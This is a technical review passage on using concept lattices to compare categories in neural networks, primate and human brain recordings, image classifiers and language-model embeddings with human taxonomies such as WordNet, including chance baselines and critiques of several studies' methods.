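Their results at higher thresholds help to separate size from quality, because all methods produced hierarchies of similar size there. The methods are compared on F′, the harmonic mean of F and the share of the reference concepts that the learned hierarchy contains. With every method at its best threshold, the lattice scored about 6 points higher than the next-best method in both domains. With hierarchies of similar size, the difference fell to about 1 point in tourism and between 3.5 and 4.5 points in finance.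 Much of the advantage in tourism therefore came from size. Cimiano and colleagues did not test statistical significance, so the 1-point difference may be due to chance.

These scores also depend on a lenient measure. When Cimiano and colleagues compared the clusters directly with the reference classes, the results were much poorer. They did not publish those results but describe them as similar to the 3 to 17 per cent precision of a study on biomedical text. Agreement between people can show how much agreement is reasonable to expect from a network. Maedche and Staab measured it by having several people model tourism independently and then comparing their hierarchies.

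### Maps between lattices

A map between two hierarchies compares their structure as a whole. Priss's *Conceptual Alignment with Formal Concept Analysis* (2019) defines conceptual alignment as an order-preserving partial isomorphism. It pairs some concepts of one lattice with concepts of another, so that one concept lies below a second exactly when the first concept's partner lies below the second's. Alignment is total when the pairing covers every concept in both lattices.

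Priss proposes the idea in a thought experiment about the senses. A person should form the same concepts of shape whether they see small objects or feel them, so a lattice for sight and one for touch should align. Size and weight also align for most everyday objects, though a lead ball is an exception.

According to Priss, joining the reduced tables of two totally aligned lattices gives a lattice of the same form. Without any alignment, the joined lattice can be as large as the direct product, which has one concept for every pair of concepts from the two lattices. The growth of the joined lattice can therefore be used to measure disagreement. Adding the zoological classes to the network's table creates no new concepts at 0.35, one at 0.5 and two at 0.65, where intersecting the mammals with the fliers also produces {bat}.

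A map from a taxonomy to a lattice can preserve order while pairing categories with concepts that have different members. At 0.5, we can map animals, mammals and birds to the extents with the same members, the empty concept to the empty concept, and carnivorans to {bat}. Like carnivorans in the tree, the bat's concept is below mammals and neither above nor below birds. The whole taxonomy therefore fits into the lattice, even though the bat is the only one of the three mammals that is not a carnivoran. A comparison can exclude such matches by also requiring each pair of concepts to have the same or similar extents.

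A still stricter map preserves meets and joins. If every taxonomic class is an exact extent, the meets agree because both lattices form them by intersection, but the joins can still differ. Suppose the taxonomy also has a class for bats. The smallest taxonomic class that contains both bats and birds is "animal", but the smallest extent in the network's lattice that contains both is the fliers. Comparing joins shows where the network puts a category between two classes and their nearest common ancestor.

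Zhang and colleagues also test approximate matches with round trips. They map a human class to its counterpart in the network, then map that counterpart back to the human class that fits it best. At 0.5, the best extent for carnivorans is {dog, cat, bat}, but the human class that best fits this extent is "mammal", so the round trip fails. The test detects cases where one extent is the best match for several classes.

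### Agreement by chance

A lattice with many extents can match human classes just because it has so many. In the extreme case where every set of objects is an extent, recall is perfect for any taxonomy, even one that sorts animals alphabetically.

Chance matches become more likely as the lattice grows and as the matching rule loosens. Twenty objects have 15,504 subsets of five. If a lattice has 1,550 extents of that size, a random class of five objects has a 10 per cent chance of being one of them. If an extent also counts as a match when one of its five members is replaced by an object outside the class, 76 sets match the class instead of one.

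One way to find the chance level is to permute the object labels. The analyst keeps the lattice fixed, randomly shuffles the animals' names, and recalculates the agreement. Repeating this many times shows how often a lattice of the same size and shape would match the taxonomy equally well if it were unrelated to the animals' identities. With five animals, we can check all 120 permutations.

| Threshold | Recall | Mean recall after permutation | Permutations with at least the original recall |
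|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 13% |
| 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 13% |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |

At 0.5, for example, the extents include two of the ten possible pairs of animals and two of the ten triples. Mammals, carnivorans and birds therefore each match in 20 per cent of permutations, and the class of all animals always matches, so on average 1.6 of the four classes match by chance. Even the perfect recall at 0.35 occurs by chance in one permutation out of fifteen, so five animals are too few to establish agreement.

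A corrected score subtracts the chance level from the observed score and divides the result by the largest possible improvement over chance: (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). The recall of 0.75 at 0.5 becomes 0.58, and the recall of 0.25 at 0.85 becomes zero.

If each row is a single picture, permuting the labels picture by picture makes the test too easy to pass. It would scatter the label "sparrow" across the lattice, so any network that grouped similar pictures would beat chance, even if it didn't place sparrows near eagles. A test of the hierarchy above the species level should keep all pictures of a species together and permute only the species names.

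Another method shuffles the table itself but preserves the number of crosses in each row and column. It repeatedly picks two objects and two units, where the first object activates only the first unit and the second object activates only the second, and swaps which unit each object activates. In the example at 0.5, the cat activates u1 but not u2, and the sparrow activates u2 but not u1. After the swap, the cat activates u2 and the sparrow activates u1. The objects that activate u1 are now the dog, the bat and the sparrow, so the mammals are no longer an extent.

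Shuffling the table while keeping its row and column totals tests whether the agreement comes only from how broad the units are and how many units each object activates. Of the 156 tables with the same totals as the example at 0.5, 18 (12 per cent) contain at least three of the four classes. Unlike permuting labels, shuffling can change the size and shape of the lattice, so testing whether a large lattice is responsible for the agreement requires permuting labels as well.

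Both methods must repeat every choice the analyst made using the taxonomy. If the analyst tried nine thresholds and reported the best result, they must also try all nine on each permuted or shuffled version and keep the best result. Otherwise they would be comparing the actual network's best score from nine thresholds with random scores that each come from only one.

Measures of disagreement also need a baseline. Zhang and colleagues found that when one human category was nested in another, the matching sets in the network were not nested in 27 per cent of cases. The figure was 1.4 per cent for random subsets, so the matching method alone does not explain the failures. None of these baselines shows that training produced the agreement, because that would require a comparison with an untrained network.

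### Categories that cross the taxonomy

Precision counts the fliers and the hunters as errors, as it would a meaningless set of animals. Recall is the appropriate measure for testing whether a network has the human classes, because extra categories are irrelevant to that question. If the aim is instead to test whether the network organises animals as zoologists do, the fliers are a difference, though not necessarily a fault.

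Precision is also bound to be low for large lattices. Even the smallest lattice from Hirth and Hanika's fruit networks has about twenty times as many concepts as the largest possible taxonomy of the same fruit and vegetables has nodes, so its precision can be at most about 5 per cent.

Dividing the unmatched extents into two groups is more informative. Some could be added to the taxonomy as new classes, because each contains, is contained in, or is disjoint from every existing class. For example, if a taxonomy lists thirty kinds of bird directly under "bird", a network's category of seabirds could be added between "bird" and the kinds of seabird. Other extents only partly overlap an existing class, so the taxonomy would no longer be a tree if they were added. The fliers partly overlap the mammals, and the hunters partly overlap both the mammals and the birds. No new class would fit in the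 five-animal taxonomy, because every class with more than two members already divides into two parts.

People may still use a category that crosses the tree. In the tourism example of Cimiano and colleagues, "rentable" covers apartments, cars and bikes. They note that "driveable" could be renamed "vehicle", but that it is hard to find a suitable noun for everything that can be rented. Such a category would lower the lattice's measured agreement with a taxonomy of nouns, although people planning a holiday would understand it. To distinguish such categories from accidental groupings, an analyst can compare the crossing extents with a second human classification, such as one by use, habitat or diet, and calculate a separate chance level for that comparison.

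## Lattices from brain recordings and image classifiers

The first concept lattices built from neural activity used recordings from a monkey's brain, and later studies applied the method to human brain scans and image classifiers. The researchers named the extents by looking at the pictures in them, compared the table with one person's judgements, or searched for rules that link units to human categories. None of these studies calculated recall or precision against a taxonomy.

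### Faces and round things in a monkey's visual cortex

Endres and Földiák used recordings of 26 cells in a macaque's STSa, a part of the temporal lobe with cells that respond to faces and other complex shapes. The 1,704 pictures shown to the monkey included human and monkey heads and bodies, other animals, fruit, outdoor scenes, abstract drawings and cartoons. The monkey saw only 600 or 1,200 of them while any one cell was being recorded, so a table of all the cells and pictures would have had gaps.

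To find blocks of cells and pictures with no missing data, they built a preliminary formal context in which a cross meant that they had data for that cell and picture. Each formal concept of this context was such a block, and they chose large ones. The 2008 paper analyses one block of 364 pictures and 13 cells and another of 600 pictures and 12 cells. The 2010 extension by Endres and colleagues uses a block of 310 pictures and 16 cells.

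Faces formed the clearest hierarchy. One part of the lattice for 364 pictures contained only faces. The object concepts of human and cartoon faces were at the top of this part, with three cells in their intents. Most of the lower object concepts belonged to single monkey faces, and the lowest had seven cells. In the lattice for 310 pictures, the faces of the monkey's caregivers were also near the bottom, and views of the back of the head were separate from front and side views. Both papers interpret the order as a sign that a monkey's brain represents other monkeys in more detail than humans or cartoons.

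A zoologist would place monkeys and humans side by side as primates. In the lattice, individual monkeys had narrow categories of their own, while human faces appeared only in more general ones, much as the dog's smallest category in the five-animal example was the general one for mammals. But a low position in the lattice only means that a picture activated many of the recorded cells, so recording a few more cells that responded to cartoons would have moved the cartoon faces down.

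The lattice for 600 pictures had one group of concepts for faces and another whose members were mostly round, whether or not they were faces. A concept below both groups contained pictures with both characteristics. Endres and Földiák think this points to a product of experts, a type of statistical model that Geoffrey Hinton described in 1999. Several "experts" each score an item on one aspect, and the model multiplies their scores, so one very low score is enough to rule the item out. If the scores can only be 0 or 1, an item passes only when every expert gives it a 1. With one cell per expert, the items that pass are the intersection of the cells' columns.

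Finding a concept below both groups is weak evidence for such a code, because every concept lattice contains the intersection of any two extents. The cells' independence is better evidence. Endres and colleagues found that most cells' columns lay directly below the top concept, so activity in one cell usually did not imply activity in another, and each cell added its own constraint. But noise could also produce this pattern, since one missed response is enough to break an implication between two cells.

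To check the names, Endres and Földiák randomly reassigned the pictures to the recorded responses. This left the shape of the lattice unchanged but mixed up its extents, and a "naive" observer could no longer find labels such as "round" or "face". The result makes it unlikely that people would have found a name for just any set of pictures. However, the check was informal, and shuffling single pictures makes such a test easy to pass.

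Priss draws a stronger conclusion from the same lattices, although she does not claim that the brain computes a lattice. She regards extents such as "side view of head" and "round items" as concepts that correspond to natural language, and suggests that such concepts form in the visual cortex as well as in language areas. In her account, each cell responds to a core group of similar pictures and to some others. If these others differ from cell to cell, intersecting the columns removes them, so a category can be clearer in the lattice than in any single cell.

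Whether the brain uses these categories is an open question. Endres and colleagues point out that a neuron could detect a quite specific category through connections to only about seven other cells, those in the category's intent. This would be consistent with how real neurons are wired, since each connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. To find out whether it happens, Endres and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on cells recorded simultaneously.

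### Features from human brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, a coarser and less direct sign of neural activity than spikes, but it lets researchers ask the person in the scanner about the pictures they see. In *Understanding the Semantic Structure of Human fMRI Brain Recordings*, Endres, Adam and colleagues (2012) scanned one man while he looked at 72 grey-scale photographs.

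The photographs had a built-in taxonomy of eight groups: mammals, birds, vegetables, flowers, furniture, vehicles, tools and musical instruments. Each group had three kinds, and each kind had three examples. The bears, for instance, were a panda, a brown bear and a polar bear. The man saw each photograph 96 times over seven days. He had to press one key for photographs and another for silhouettes, so the task did not require him to think about categories.

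The study compared the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which helps to identify objects, with the primary visual cortex (V1), where cortical processing of images begins. A scan divides the brain into voxels, blocks of tissue about three millimetres wide. From the 300 most active voxels in each region, Endres and colleagues kept the 100 whose signals were most informative about which picture the man was seeing.

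They first tried a separate threshold for each voxel, but the signals were so noisy that the lattices were huge and impossible to interpret. They then looked for patterns across voxels, using the model

V = A₁f₁ + A₂f₂ + … + A_K f_K + noise.

Here V contains the 100 voxel values for one presentation of a picture. Each f is a pattern of non-negative values over the voxels, and each A is 1 if the picture uses that pattern and 0 otherwise. A picture has the same A values every time it appears, which averages out much of the noise. The procedure estimates the patterns and the A values together, and the A values for all the pictures form the formal context. It uses the identity of each picture but not the group the picture belongs to.

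Of the models with two to ten features, the one with eight gave roughly the best balance between fit and simplicity. Its lattice had more than 200 of the 256 possible concepts, so most combinations of features were intents. Endres and colleagues therefore described the smaller lattices for two and five features, which they say show the same main structures.

With two features, the IT table split the photographs into a group of 22 and a group of 50. The smaller group contained all 18 animals and four other pictures, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A group of 22 pictures can contain at most seven complete kinds. If we shuffled the names of the 24 kinds but kept the three pictures of each kind together, all six kinds of animal would therefore end up in that group in at most one shuffle out of about 19,000.

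The experimenters had counted vegetables and flowers as animate, but at least 14 of the 18 plants were in the larger group, with the furniture and tools. With five features, one group contained 14 pictures, all of animals, another contained 13 pictures, including nine of plants, and two consisted almost entirely of man-made objects. The separation of plants from man-made objects was new compared with earlier studies of IT. But each group consists of pictures with identical rows, so the groups show how the features sorted the pictures and reveal little about how the categories nest.

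V1 mixed animals with other objects, and some of its groups seemed to depend on shape, such as being thin or round. With five features, the pictures had 21 different rows in the V1 table and 12 in the IT table. V1 would therefore be more useful for identifying individual pictures, although IT had more meaningful categories. As with the thresholds for the five animals, the table that best distinguishes the objects may not be the one that best groups them.

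### Agreement with one person's ratings

Outside the scanner, the man rated the similarity of every pair of photographs from 1 to 7. Endres and colleagues compared these ratings with the features using Amos Tversky's contrast model. In this model, one pair is at least as similar as another if it meets three conditions:

- The two objects share every attribute that the other pair shares.
- Every attribute that separates the two objects also separates the other pair in the same direction.
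- Both objects lack every attribute that both objects in the other pair lack.

In the five-animal example at a threshold of 0.5, the sparrow and the eagle are at least as similar as the bat and the eagle. The sparrow and the eagle share u2 and u3, both lack u1, and differ only on u4, while the bat and the eagle share only u2 and differ on the other three units. Many pairs can't be ranked against each other. For example, the dog and the cat share u1, while the sparrow and the eagle share u2 and u3, so neither pair shares everything that the other does.

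Endres and colleagues measured agreement by how often the man's ratings followed the model's order when it ranked two pairs. They also tested familiarity. They expected the brain to use fewer features for familiar things because this would save energy, so if one picture's features were a subset of another's, the first picture should have been at least as familiar to him. To get the chance levels, they shuffled the pictures about a thousand times.

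| Features | Similarity agreement | Chance | Familiarity agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.614 | 0.672 | 0.573 |
| 5 | 0.755 | 0.617 | 0.611 | 0.572 |
| 8 | 0.812 | 0.623 | 0.631 | 0.572 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.631 | 0.635 | 0.572 |

The chance levels are above one half because equal ratings also count as agreement. Agreement on similarity was significantly above chance for every number of features from two to ten. Agreement on familiarity was significantly above chance for only five of these nine numbers, and not for the preferred model, which has eight features.

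The similarity scores show that the features track something the man also perceived, but this could be shape or meaning. Comparing the scores for V1 and IT might have helped to separate the two, but the study reports no such comparison. The shuffling was again picture by picture, so a table could beat chance just by grouping the three bears. The test also compares rows of the table, so it does not check whether any extent matches a group such as birds or tools. The three-level plan of the photographs would have allowed that check.

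The familiarity result also conflicts with the usual reading of the monkey recordings. Other monkeys and caregivers, all familiar to the monkey, activated the most cells and were at the bottom of the lattice. In the human study, the picture with all five features was a recumbent bicycle, which the man rated as very unfamiliar. The attributes in the two studies are very different, but the contrast suggests that depth in a lattice has no fixed meaning. A picture may be at the bottom because the brain represents it in detail, or because it is unusual and provokes a strong response.

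### Conceptual views and merged fruits

In artificial networks, researchers can read every unit in a layer without noise and see how the network uses it. Hirth and Hanika combine both kinds of information in a "conceptual view", a pair of tables whose columns are the units of the last hidden layer. The object view has a row O(g) for each picture g, containing the activation of every unit. The class view has a row W(c) for each output class c, containing the weights from the units to that class.

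The network's score for class c on picture g is O(g) · W(c) + b, the weighted sum of the activations plus a constant b. The rows O(g) and W(c) each have one entry per unit, so an analyst can compare pictures and classes as points in the same space. Dichotomic scaling turns each table into a formal context, which Hirth and Hanika call symbolic.

The five Fruits-360 networks with 16 Tanh units have accuracies between 94 and 99 per cent. In three of them, each of the 131 classes had its own row in the symbolic class view at a threshold of zero. In each of the other two, one pair of classes shared a row: cherry and plum in the network based on InceptionV3, and two kinds of apple in the one based on EfficientNet-B0.

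Both mergers match botanical classification, since cherries and plums belong to the same genus and the two apples to the same species. But each pair also looks alike, so we can't tell from the mergers whether the networks group fruits by ancestry or appearance. A pair that looks alike but is botanically distant would be a better test.

A merger could also occur by chance. With 16 units there are 65,536 possible rows, and 131 classes form 8,515 pairs. If the signs of the weights were independent coin tosses, we would expect 0.13 matching pairs per network, or 0.65 in five networks, compared with the two that occurred. Both mergers involved related fruits, however, which suggests a real similarity.

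Hirth and Hanika also counted how many concepts each pair of these four fruits shared. Cherry and plum were quite distinct in ResNet50 but merged in InceptionV3, so the pictures alone did not make the merger inevitable. The counts can exaggerate differences, because one more shared unit can double the number of shared concepts. They also drew the concepts that contain plum and coloured those that also contain the cherry or the apples. The drawing shows where these fruits separate, but not why, because the units have no names.

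### Rules that link units to taxa

To interpret the units, Hirth and Hanika added a table of human knowledge about the fruits. Its attributes were colours and shapes, along with taxa (named groups in biological classification) from the German and English Wikipedia articles on each plant. They then looked for connections between this table and the units using subgroup discovery, a data-mining method that searches for combinations of attributes shared by objects that have a chosen property unusually often.

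The search can infer unit activity from human attributes and human attributes from unit activity. In the first direction, it found that unit 13 is inactive for fruits that are not brown, stained, orange or star-shaped. In the second, it found that when units 13, 14 and 9 are all inactive, the fruit is orange in about 54 per cent of cases (a confidence of about 0.54).

Whether 0.54 is impressive depends on how many of the fruits are orange. If one in ten were, a fruit with this combination would be more than five times as likely to be orange as a fruit picked at random. Some combinations will also fit a small group of fruits by luck, because there are 4,480 ways to choose three of the 16 units and specify whether each is active.

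The rule concerns a colour, but other results involve taxa. Hirth and Hanika judge that the rules describe these taxa "from adequately up to very well", though some of the subgroups they found are pure but incomplete. Even a perfect rule would relate only a few units to one taxon. Comparing the whole lattice with the biological classification would also require checking how many taxa are extents, whether they nest correctly and how many other categories the lattice contains.

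### Naming units by concept induction

Subgroup discovery needs a prepared list of human attributes. Concept induction, which Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University applies to networks, instead searches a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues, in *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain the procedure for a layer of 64 units:

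1. Run a set of test pictures through the network and find each unit's highest activation.
2. Put the pictures that reach at least 80 per cent of this maximum in a positive set and those at or below 20 per cent in a negative set. Ignore the rest.
3. List the objects that people have marked in each picture, such as "door" or "table", and link each one to the Wikipedia class with exactly the same name.
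4. Search for a class, or a combination of classes, that applies to the positive pictures and not to the negative ones. The coverage score is the share of pictures in the two sets that the label places correctly.
5. Search Google Images for the label and run the results through the network. Confirm the label if the unit is active for at least 80 per cent of them.

They tested the method on an InceptionV3 network they had trained to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, streets and snowy mountains. All 64 labels had coverage scores of at least 0.88, but only 32 passed the test with new Google images. The label "little bear, cabinet dresser" had a coverage of 0.96, yet its unit was active for none of the Google images. One likely reason is that each scene has many typical objects. If a unit responds to bedrooms, any object that occurs mainly in bedrooms will separate its positive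 and negative sets.

A confirmed label can still be a poor description, because the unit may also respond to many other things. Dalal and colleagues therefore report a non-target rate. They define it in two ways, as the share of pictures without the label that activate the unit and as the share of pictures with the label that activate any other unit, but only the first definition fits their figures. Six units have the label "snowy mountain", and one of them is active for 98.75 per cent of the pictures of snowy mountains. Under the second definition, the other five would have rates at least that high, but their reported rates are between 41 and 67 per cent.

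| Label | Active for pictures with the label | Active for other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 81.25% | 23.42% |
| dishwasher | 96.20% | 24.58% |
| snowy mountain (one of six units) | 95.00% | 52.57% |
| cars (one of two units) | 97.50% | 72.79% |
| fence | 98.75% | 77.85% |

The median non-target rate across the 32 confirmed units is about 53 per cent, so a typical unit is active for about half of the pictures that don't match its label. If one picture in ten showed a snowy mountain, only about one in six of the pictures that activated the unit in the third row would show a snowy mountain.

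Dalal and colleagues also compared response strength on Google images they had set aside. In 29 of the 32 cases, the unit responded significantly more strongly to pictures with its label. The exceptions were one unit for "cars", one for "field" and the one for "plant". Most of the labels therefore describe a real preference, which is weaker than a yes/no boundary.

### Named units as attributes

An analyst could use these names as column headings in a formal context. A concept's intent would then be a list such as "skyscraper, crosswalk", which is easier to interpret than two unit numbers. The extents would stay the same, since they depend only on which pictures activate which units.

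The names fit the columns only if the cut-offs used for naming match those used to build the columns. In the five-animal example, u1 has a highest activation of 0.9, which gives naming cut-offs of 0.72 and 0.18. The dog and the cat are positive, the sparrow and the eagle are negative, and the bat falls between the cut-offs and is left out. "Mammal" and "carnivoran" therefore both have a perfect coverage score. But at a threshold of 0.5 the column also contains the bat, so "carnivoran" would be the wrong name. The same problem can arise in the larger study. The names came from pictures near each unit's maximum, but the published medians suggest that in the later tests a unit counted as active at almost any value above zero.

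Several columns can also have the same name. The six units for snowy mountains probably have different extents, and their intersections would add more concepts labeled "snowy mountain". Merging the six columns would remove these extra concepts but also hide any real differences between the units.

If we arranged the named units by their places in the Wikipedia hierarchy, counting the result as agreement with that hierarchy would be circular, so the test has to use the activations. For example, if one unit is named "skyscraper" and another "building", we can check whether the pictures that activate the first also activate the second. With non-target rates around one half, few such inclusions are likely to be exact.

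Concept induction could also name whole extents. The pictures in an extent would be the positive set and all the others the negative set, so the method would use every picture and the name would apply to the same boundary as the concept. It could replace the observer who found the "roundish" things in the monkey's lattice, provided someone had marked which objects were round.

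## Language-model embeddings compared with WordNet

Xiong starts with properties that people recognise, looks for them in a language model's activations, and checks whether the result agrees with WordNet. The studies of brains and image classifiers instead found groups first and looked for human names afterwards.

The work builds on the Linear Representation Hypothesis, the idea that a language model represents a property such as "can fly" as a direction in the space of its activations. Moving a vector along that direction should make the property more likely without affecting unrelated properties. Xiong adds, in the Lattice Representation Hypothesis, that many such directions, each with a threshold, together define a concept lattice.

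### From words to half-spaces

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the synsets in one domain of WordNet. The five domains are animals, plants, food, events and cognition.
2. Ask GPT-4o for yes/no properties that help to classify the members of the domain, then have it mark which synsets have which properties. Xiong treats the resulting table as the correct formal context.
3. Run each synonym through the language model under study and average the final-layer vectors to get one vector per synset.
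4. For each property, calculate the direction that best separates the synsets with the property from those without it.
5. Project the synset vectors onto this direction and put the threshold halfway between the averages of the two groups.

The fourth step uses a regularised linear discriminant:

d = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

μ₊ and μ₋ are the average vectors of the synsets with and without the property. The matrices Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how much the vectors vary within each group, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. The formula takes the difference between the averages and gives less weight to entries that vary a lot within the groups. Suppose the vectors have only two entries, and the average for flying animals is 1 higher than the average for other animals on both. If the variance within each group is 4 on the first entry and 1 on the second, the second entry gets four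 times the weight (ignoring λ).

Each property's direction and threshold define a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, and the synsets inside it get a cross for that property. A concept whose intent has several properties corresponds to the region where all their half-spaces overlap. Birds of prey, for example, would lie where the half-space for flying overlaps the one for hunting.

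Xiong also shows that moving the origin of the space can often set every threshold to zero at once, so that a positive projection means "has the property". This works for any thresholds if the directions are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

Xiong proves that the half-spaces always produce a complete lattice, but every yes/no table produces one, so the evidence for the hypothesis has to come from the experiments. He also notes that one kind of category may not fit the model. If a network arranges the months in a circle, a single flat boundary can't separate every other month from the rest.

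### Recovering the table

The first experiment tests how well the half-spaces reproduce GPT-4o's table. Xiong uses three openly available language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Xiong labels the fitted directions "linear" in the results and compares them with a random baseline and a "mean" baseline, which uses average vectors. The table shows the size of each domain and the F1 scores for Llama, in per cent.

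| Domain | Synsets | Properties | Random | Mean | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 45.3 | 63.7 | 82.5 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 47.3 | 63.3 | 82.4 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 46.4 | 68.1 | 80.1 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 48.6 | 63.9 | 71.5 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 50.1 | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Gemma has the highest score, 83.2 for both animals and plants. Its mean baseline scores 50.1 to 56.3, little better than chance, so the correction for variation within the groups makes a large difference. Mistral scores slightly lower than the other two models in most domains.

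Xiong mentions a training set but does not say which synsets it contains or whether the scores come from other synsets. This matters because the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can split 1,009 points into almost any two groups. If Xiong had tested on the same synsets used to find the directions, the scores for events should have been close to perfect. They are the lowest of the five, which suggests that Xiong either tested on new synsets or regularised strongly.

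An F1 score of 83 still leaves many wrong cells. The random baseline has precision and recall near 50, which suggests that Xiong averages the scores for "has the property" and "lacks the property". If each animal property applied to a fifth of the synsets, a method that found 78 per cent of the true crosses and wrongly added crosses to 8.4 per cent of the empty cells would have an averaged F1 of about 83. For an animal with 20 of the 100 properties, the method would miss about four crosses and add about seven false ones.

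The lattice is much more sensitive to such errors than the F1 score is. In the five-animal example, one wrong cross for the sparrow removed the category of mammals. At the error rate in this calculation, about 11 per cent of the cells in the animal table, some 80,000, would be wrong. The properties can clearly be read from the vectors, but the exact extents would probably differ a great deal from those of GPT-4o's table.

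### An inclusion score for "is a kind of"

The second experiment compares the vectors with WordNet's hierarchy. The table also has rows for general synsets, so "bird" has a row and so does "sparrow". In an exact table, the object concept of "sparrow" lies at or below that of "bird" if "sparrow" has every attribute that "bird" has. With so many wrong cells, this test would almost always fail. If "sparrow" shares 20 attributes with "bird" and each has an independent 78 per cent chance of appearing in the "sparrow" row, all 20 will appear less than 1 per cent of the time.

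Xiong therefore uses a graded test. Each synset has a profile π, which lists its projections onto all the property directions. He scales the profile so that the squares of its values add up to 1. The score for "A is a kind of B" is then

Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) · σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)),

where both sums run over all properties m, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and φ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ). The function σ turns A's value for a property into a number between 0 and 1. The function φ turns B's value into a weight, so properties that are strong in B count for more.

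Suppose there are two properties, flying and hunting. A has the profile (0.8, 0.6), as birds of prey might, and B has the profile (1, 0), as birds in general might. For A in B, the weights are 1.313 and 0.693, and A's values become 0.690 and 0.646:

(1.313 × 0.690 + 0.693 × 0.646) / (1.313 + 0.693) = 0.675

For B in A, the weights are 1.171 and 1.037, and B's values become 0.731 and 0.500, which gives a score of 0.623. The score is higher in the correct direction because A has both properties to some degree and B has only one.

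However, the scores are hard to interpret as degrees of inclusion. Each score is a weighted average of σ applied to values in a scaled profile. Those values are at most 1, so the score cannot exceed σ(1), or 0.731, even for a concept in itself. In the example, A and B score 0.669 and 0.651 in themselves, both lower than the score for A in B. With a cut-off of 0.67, A would count as a kind of B but not as a kind of A.

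With more properties, the range of scores is even narrower. If the squares of 100 values add up to 1, a typical value is 0.1, so every score in the animal domain must lie between about 0.475 and 0.525. Such small differences can still rank pairs correctly, but a yes/no answer needs a carefully chosen cut-off, and Xiong does not say how he chose his.

### Agreement with WordNet's links

The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for WordNet's "is a kind of" pairs. The random and mean baselines are for Llama.

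| Domain | Random | Mean | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 47.3 | 66.7 | 77.1 | 75.1 | 72.1 |
| Plants | 47.6 | 63.8 | 70.4 | 71.4 | 57.1 |
| Food | 33.3 | 55.7 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 62.0 |
| Events | 50.2 | 59.1 | 68.3 | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Cognition | 49.8 | 56.8 | 69.6 | 66.4 | 61.1 |

The best score is 77.1, compared with about 50 for guessing. The random baseline for food illustrates this, with a precision of 25, a recall of 50 and an F1 of 33.3. Giving every pair the same answer would produce exactly these scores if half the pairs are true and the scores are averages over the two possible answers. In that case, Llama's recall of 75.9 for food means that about three in four of its answers are correct.

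Xiong writes that the fitted directions consistently beat both baselines, but for Mistral on plants their F1 score is 57.1, below the 60.5 of the model's mean baseline.

The test's difficulty depends on how Xiong selected the false pairs, which he does not describe. If he chose them at random, most will join unrelated synsets, such as "sparrow" and "beetle", and a simple similarity measure could reject them. Reversed pairs ("a bird is a kind of sparrow") and siblings ("a sparrow is a kind of eagle") would be much harder to reject. The mean baseline's score of 66.7 for animals suggests that similarity alone accounts for a good part of the result.

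Xiong takes the scores as strong evidence that the embeddings have a partial order, but testing pairs separately does not show that the answers form one. A partial order must be transitive, and neither a graded score with a cut-off nor tolerant inclusion guarantees transitivity.

The experiment also does not use the lattice that the half-spaces define. Two profiles can have a high inclusion score even if neither synset's row contains the other's, and the score gives no information about unnamed categories between them. Counting the taxonomic classes that are extents would require the closure test.

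Comparing GPT-4o's table with WordNet would show how high the scores could go, since the two may disagree. For example, a penguin is a bird in WordNet but would get no cross for "can fly". If "bird" has that cross, "penguin" does not lie below it, however accurately the network reproduces the table. Xiong does not report how many of WordNet's links follow from GPT-4o's table, so we can't tell whether the missing agreement comes from the network or from the choice of properties.

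### Meets and joins

The third experiment tests whether the profiles of two concepts can be combined into the profile of their meet or join. In each domain, Xiong sampled 200 pairs of synsets that have at least one common descendant and one common ancestor. The correct meet is the lowest shared descendant, and the correct join is the lowest shared hypernym. The method ranks all candidate synsets by how closely their profiles match the combined profile. The measure is the mean reciprocal rank, in which each pair scores 1 if the correct synset comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on.

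The combined profiles did better than a random ranking and a ranking of candidates by similarity to the average of the two vectors. Xiong gives these results only as a chart. The advantage was largest for animals, plants and food.

The formulas for the combined profiles contradict the definition they are meant to implement. Definition 7 forms the meet by taking the union of the two sets of attributes, as formal concept analysis does, since something that is both a bird and a hunter must have the attributes of both. With graded profiles, this corresponds to taking the larger value for each attribute. But equation 6 takes the smaller value for the meet and the larger for the join.

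The profiles A = (0.8, 0.6) and B = (1, 0) show the effect. If A is a kind of B, their meet should be A and their join should be B. Taking the smaller value in each position gives (0.8, 0), which scales to (1, 0), so equation 6 gives B as the meet. Taking the larger value gives (1, 0.6), which scales to about (0.86, 0.51), so the supposed join is close to A.

Both the conference paper and the latest version of Xiong's paper contain the contradiction, although the appendix of the latest version states the standard rule that a join keeps only the shared attributes. If the program followed equation 6, the experiment swapped joins and meets in its tests. The published examples suggest that the mistake may be only in the formula, because they list general words such as "animal" for joins and specific ones such as "terrier" for meets.

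Even with the right formula, many of the 200 pairs are probably easy. WordNet is almost a tree, with only 7,473 hypernyms for 7,342 synsets in the animal domain, so most of the sampled pairs are probably nested, like "bird" and "eagle". If a synset counts as its own descendant and ancestor, the correct answers for such a pair are the lower and the upper member. Categories that overlap without one containing the other, such as canines and domestic animals, would test a lattice better.

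Xiong's listed examples fit the algebra less well than he suggests. For the join of dog and wolf, the top ten terms include "predator", "canine" and "mammal", which cover both, but also "pet". For the join of sparrow and robin, they include "beak" and "nest", which are not kinds of animal. The meet of horse and zebra should be empty or nearly empty, since hardly any animal is both, but the method returns "pony", "stallion" and "foal", which are horses but not zebras. These lists look more like words related to each pair than categories above or below it.

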